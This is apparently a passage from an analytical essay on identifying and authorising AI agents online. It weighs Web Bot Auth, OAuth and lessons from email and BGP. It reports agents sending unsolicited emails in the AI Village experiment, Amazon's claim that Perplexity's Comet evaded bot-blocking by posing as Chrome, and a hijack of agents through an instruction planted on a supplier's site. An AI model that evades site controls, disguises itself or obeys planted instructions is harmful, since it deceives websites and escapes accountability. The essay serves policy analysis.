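Suppose the agent misreads Jones's instructions and orders a $900 ticket. The request has a valid signature from helper.example, so it passes the check. The airline knows the operator's domain but not which instance sent the request, which user it was acting for or what that user allowed.

Abuse is harder to handle when the agent's instance isn't identified. If helper.example has a million users and one of them uses it to test stolen credit cards, every request points to the same key directory. The airline could block the whole domain, but then Jones couldn't buy a ticket either. An operator can give two agents separate keys and directories so websites can tell them apart, but this only identifies each product, not each user's copy.

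Meunier and Major deliberately left out the user. They warn that a key tied to one person would let websites track that person, and recommend keys that represent a company or a role. The protocol also doesn't define authorization or delegation (giving an agent permission to act for someone else). A request can carry several signatures, such as one from the operator and one from a company that hosts the agent's browser, but even a signature that covers another one doesn't show that anyone gave permission.

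Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (November 2026) describes the same gap, in which websites see an intermediary where they used to see a user. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that the company now offers a Hashed User ID, which lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent without blocking the agent's other users. Cloudflare also announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take the wider problem to standards bodies, but did not name its members.

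### Showing that the user gave permission

The most established way to delegate access online is OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. The airline could send Jones to its own login page and ask whether the agent may buy a ticket for up to $300. If Jones agreed, the airline would give the agent an access token, which is data representing this permission. The agent would include the token with its order, and the airline's software would reject the $900 ticket if it recorded and enforced the spending limit.

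Many access tokens work for anyone who has them, so a thief could use a stolen one. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to bind a token to a key held by the application. The agent would have to sign with that key to use the token, so a thief would need the key as well. The proposal uses the same signature standard as Web Bot Auth, which could make the two easier to combine. It is an individual draft without the IETF's endorsement.

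OAuth doesn't replace an agent ID. As Chan and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper, a token works with one service. If Jones's agent also books a hotel, the token it uses there doesn't show that the same agent bought the plane ticket. Nor does a token link a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session at IETF 127, held in San Francisco in November 2026, of the groups responsible for OAuth and for WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments), which works on identifying running software. Participants discussed whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. OAuth's designers hadn't always been precise about this, and the distinction matters more when an agent can create sub-agents during a task.

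A separate exploratory session, AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability), dealt with tracing who had delegated what to whom. Flanagan emphasises that a website can sometimes check an agent's authority without learning who granted it. An airline needs a passenger's name to issue a ticket, but a paid fare-search service might only need to know that the agent has a valid subscription.

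*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) also lists the OpenID Foundation, the Linux Foundation and the International Telecommunication Union among the organisations working on parts of AI standards. Flanagan found less direct duplication between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium than one might expect, but an airline may still have to combine several standards to handle one purchase.

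*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, suggests that a service could first check the operator's signature, then check whether the user's permission covers this exact action and is still valid. Finally, the service would apply its own safeguards, such as a spending cap or a message asking the customer to confirm an unusual purchase. In the ticket example, the airline could ask Jones to approve the $900 fare before charging the card.

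That confirmation would be useful even without Web Bot Auth or OAuth, because some agents work inside the user's own browser and may look exactly like the user. The airline might see only that Jones had logged in and ordered an expensive ticket.

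## Does email's history show that agents should be identified early?

With Web Bot Auth, the airline can learn which company runs Jones's agent, but not which copy placed the order or whether Jones approved it. Some writers want to close such gaps soon, before agents become as hard to change as email was. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Email's lack of a sender check caused serious harm.
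2. So many people relied on email by the time engineers added checks that the repair took decades.
3. The protocols for agents are still easy to change.
4. Therefore, developers should build identification into those protocols now.

### Who draws the comparison

Nullproof Studio's website says the industry has "the next six to twelve months" to build an open identity layer for agents. It warns that adding trust later would take decades, "as SMTP and DKIM demonstrated".

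Others use the comparison more cautiously. Brian Carpenter, a former chair of the IETF, made it on 7 August 2026 in *deterioration of email*, a message to a mailing list on internet history. Carpenter wrote that email had led to "large-scale trustworthiness, identity, and garbage problems", but that with networked AI agents "you ain't seen nothing yet". Carpenter was predicting worse trouble, and didn't propose early identification as the remedy. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) compares the problem of agents that lie about themselves with the problem of spam. It predicts that signed identification will have similarly mixed results, reducing casual abuse while sophisticated attackers move to more expensive methods.

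*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues) also warns about lock-in, but its example is BGP, the internet's routing protocol, and it mentions email only in passing.

### How much harm came from the missing check?

The forged message to Jones worked because email had no sender check, but most spam was profitable without forgery because sending was cheap. Suppose, with invented figures, that a spammer pays $100 to send a million messages, and ten recipients buy counterfeit pills, earning the spammer $30 each. The campaign makes $200. It still makes $190 if the spammer has to register a domain for $10 and publish the right records, but it makes nothing if no bank will process the pill seller's card payments.

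Research on real spam businesses supports the same conclusion. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, cite 2011 work by Levchenko and colleagues that traced spam revenue. They found that spam came from infected computers all over the world, but the revenue passed through a relatively small number of sales and payment services. They identified these services as the part of the business most exposed to intervention.

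A supporter of early identification could reply that sender authentication gave spam filters something more reliable to judge than an IP address. Gamba and colleagues agree that it created a new basis for reputation. They also report that the best-resourced criminals adapted by moving from bulk spam to targeted phishing and business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier. The first premise therefore holds for spoofing but is much weaker if "harm" includes all the spam that people received.

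### The AI Village emails

AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue open-ended goals. On 22 December 2025 its organisers asked ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could, and to get confirmation that people appreciated them. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to developers and educators, according to the project's own page, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025).

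One email went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, who responded furiously in public. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the incident from the project's published logs. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a change to Go's code, a step that reveals the author's email. It then wrote the message on the ordinary Gmail website and clicked Send.

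The message came from claude-opus-4.5@agentvillage.org. It named AI Village, linked to the project and carried a notice that the sender was an AI system. The published accounts don't include the message's SPF, DKIM and DMARC results, but it would normally have passed these checks because the agents used Google Workspace accounts at the project's own domain. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* describes the agents as using "authenticated, legitimate infrastructure".

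Passing an authentication check would have confirmed that the message came from agentvillage.org, which the sender's address already indicated. Pike knew where the message came from and was angry that a machine had sent the thanks.

Fuller identification might have helped a little. Willison saw comments from people who blamed Anthropic for the email, although Anthropic had no part in running the experiment. An ID that named the operator could have shown them who was responsible. But complaints reached the operator without one. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop", according to the project's AI-written summary. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, then told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and admitted that the team should probably have done so sooner.

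A machine-readable label could also have let Pike refuse all unsolicited mail from agents, but only if agents carried the label. Willison points out that an agent with free use of a browser could register for a webmail account elsewhere. Its messages could then pass every check for the webmail company's domain, with no sign that an agent had sent them.

Some later emails better support the case for identification. The security expert Bruce Schneier published one in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. Its sender said that it was an AI agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, and that its rules barred it from borrowing its operator's identity. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes an email of 8 September 2026 from an agent called Christopher, which also said it was an AI. Kgomo wondered who would take responsibility for the exchange if Kgomo replied.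 Identity binding could show who that is, which SPF, DKIM and DMARC can't do.

### Does late repair always take decades?

The internet's separate networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses each can reach. Any network can announce a route to any other, and BGP cannot verify the announcement. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally sent its routing information to the wider internet, which brought YouTube down worldwide. As Chan and colleagues explain, a verifiable version of BGP has spread slowly despite such incidents, because each network gains little from switching until enough others do.

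SPF had much the same problem, so BGP is a second example supporting the second premise. But Chan and colleagues draw a different conclusion from BGP. They worry about any insecure or harmful infrastructure that becomes too common to replace, and they recommend adopting good procedures for updating it. Their warning also applies to identification, because if every website required the same badly designed agent ID, replacing it could be as hard as repairing email.

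HTTPS, which encrypts connections between browsers and websites, is a more encouraging precedent. It dates from the mid-1990s, but most ordinary web pages remained unencrypted for about two decades. Adoption then rose quickly, and by the early 2020s most page loads used HTTPS. Faster processors had sped up encryption, website owners could get the necessary certificates for free, and browsers had begun to warn people about unencrypted sites.

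HTTPS was easier to add than secure BGP routing because a website could protect its own visitors without waiting for other websites. Web Bot Auth has a similar advantage, since if helper.example signs its requests and the airline checks them, both can benefit even if nobody else takes part. An ID that follows a task across several companies is more like secure BGP routing. If Jones's agent creates a sub-agent to book a hotel, the hotel has to recognise the ID before anyone can use it to connect the hotel booking to the airline booking. The case for starting early is therefore stronger for IDs that span companies than for signed requests.

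The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to outside tools and data, offers some recent evidence about the third premise. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and within a year it was the de facto standard. *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) reports that its authentication system came later and that many servers were slow to implement it. "We could have been more deliberate about designing an authentication system," said Colvin, an interviewee involved with the protocol, though he thought that delays of weeks or months were remarkably short. The comparison with email is loose, because MCP's system controls access to accounts and doesn't identify agents to strangers, but developers still changed a widely adopted agent protocol in far less time than email took.

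An early standard can also fail. ADSP, for example, failed because it didn't suit mailing lists. An agent ID designed today could likewise fail if people use agents in ways its designers didn't expect.

### Will companies build it anyway?

There is less need to push for early identification if companies will identify agents without outside pressure. Alan Chan, lead author of *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that private companies have strong incentives to build most of what agents need. Websites want to distinguish useful agents from malicious ones, and developers want websites to admit their agents.

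Chan sees only one gap that clearly requires government action. A business may want its agent to show an official ID to a supplier, but the supplier can't verify that ID unless the government provides a way, such as a public key.

Companies have weaker incentives to prevent failures that spread across an industry. For example, several businesses might use the same company's agent to manage their stock, and an attacker could hijack all the agents by planting one malicious instruction on a supplier's website. Chan thinks the case for government involvement is stronger here, but for now recommends monitoring rather than major intervention. Governments would also monitor whether private systems are secure, whether they treat different companies' agents fairly, and whether they work with each other.

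Email's history gives this view mixed support. Google and Yahoo broke the deadlock over DMARC without a government order, but they did so two decades after developers introduced SPF. The incentives look stronger for agents. The university lost little when its server delivered a forgery to Jones, whereas an airline may have to refund a fraudulent ticket. Several large companies already sign some of their agents' requests, though not in a way that identifies individual instances or users. Chan acknowledges that inertia at large platforms could cause delays.

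### Agents that pass for people

A mail server can check every message that arrives through SMTP and treat those that fail with suspicion, but a website that refused every unsigned request would block its human visitors. Agents already use the same pages as people, sometimes from inside a person's logged-in browser, so an identification system may cover only the agents that identify themselves.

A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity shows why identifying agents matters. In November 2025 Amazon went to court over Comet, Perplexity's browser and shopping agent. According to Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Amazon alleged that Comet evaded its bot-blocking systems and posed as a human customer by falsely identifying itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity replied that Comet was acting as the customer's authorised representative. Both claims could be true, since a customer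 can authorise an agent that the shop has barred.

Signatures wouldn't have forced Comet to identify itself, since an agent trying to pass for a person can leave them out. *Towards an Agent-First Web* adds that someone with a valid signing key can still lie about what an agent intends to do. It considers behaviour-based detection harder to evade, but notes that the infrastructure for it doesn't exist at the scale of the web and would involve monitoring what agents do.

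Websites could give agents a reason to identify themselves. Chan and colleagues describe agent channels, which are separate routes into a service for agents, perhaps with simpler pages and higher request limits. They suggest that encouraging the use of these channels may be urgent, because agents will need them less once they can handle ordinary websites well. This is a better argument for acting early than the one from email, but the opportunity is already shrinking. Agents now shop and fill in forms on pages designed for people, so a channel would have to offer more than basic access.

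### Who decides which agents get in?

Even a successful identification system could concentrate power. Gamba and colleagues compared the history of spam filtering with those of ad blockers, recommendation systems and automated financial advisers to see whether people could still challenge the rules after each technology matured.

Early spam filtering relied heavily on blocklists, shared databases of IP addresses that had sent spam. Volunteer organisations such as Spamhaus and SpamCop maintained them, and any mail server operator could subscribe. The lists had serious faults, and sometimes blocked whole regions or providers instead of individual abusers. But their criteria were relatively open, and a blocked sender could find out about the listing and dispute it.

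Spammers then began using botnets, and large email providers responded with filters trained on data from huge numbers of messages. These filters let much less spam reach people's inboxes. But the providers owned the data, and senders got no explanation when a filter rejected their message. Much of the industry's coordination moved to the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), which restricts its membership and doesn't publish its proceedings. Small senders now face barriers they often can't understand or appeal.

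Gamba and colleagues conclude that filtering improved while the organised ability to contest it "collapsed". They leave open whether the improvement required this loss, calling it "a causal question the cases do not settle". They also give more weight to the providers' private data than to authentication, so their account doesn't establish that sender checks caused the concentration. "Collapsed" may be too strong, since Spamhaus still publishes its own definition of spam and operators still use its lists.

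Agent registries could repeat the pattern. The IETF draft *Agent Identity Registry* (2026) starts from the observation that existing identity systems assume a human or a human-run organisation behind every identity. That version expired in October 2026, but others may take up the idea. Chaffer warns that if agents depend on central registries, a few gatekeepers would decide which agents can operate, and prefers credentials that an agent can use anywhere.

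Portable credentials would help, but email suggests they wouldn't be enough. Anyone with a domain can publish a DKIM key without asking permission, yet a few large providers decide whether most signed messages reach an inbox. Websites or security companies could gain similar power over signed agents.

Gamba and colleagues see early signs of this in the governance of MCP. Anyone can propose changes, and the project publishes its technical discussions. But the foundation that now hosts MCP has a governing board of large companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and gives user organisations no formal standing. Blocklists had eight years of community practice before M3AAWG appeared, whereas MCP's governance took shape within about two years of its release. Gamba and colleagues also want early action, but their priority is to give users a formal way to challenge decisions.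 A registry could do this by publishing its reasons for refusing an agent and letting the operator appeal to an independent reviewer.

### The loss of anonymity

Identity binding requires someone to collect information about users, even if websites never receive it. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity could endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. Someone who asks an agent to send documents to a journalist may have good reason not to want their name in any database.

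Agent IDs could also help attackers choose their targets. If a log of agents' activity leaked, an attacker could learn which websites a particular user's agent often visited and hide malicious instructions on one of them. The log might also show which users' agents handled large sums of money.

Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent's ID could reveal less than a name, perhaps confirming only that a real person is responsible for the agent. They don't think identity binding suits every use of agents. Identity requirements might also spread to people who don't use agents. Chan gives the example of review sites, which might demand proof of identity for every review because they can't tell which ones an AI wrote.

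Email's sender authentication verifies only the domain, so a whistleblower can still write from a webmail account under an invented name, and the message will pass the checks.
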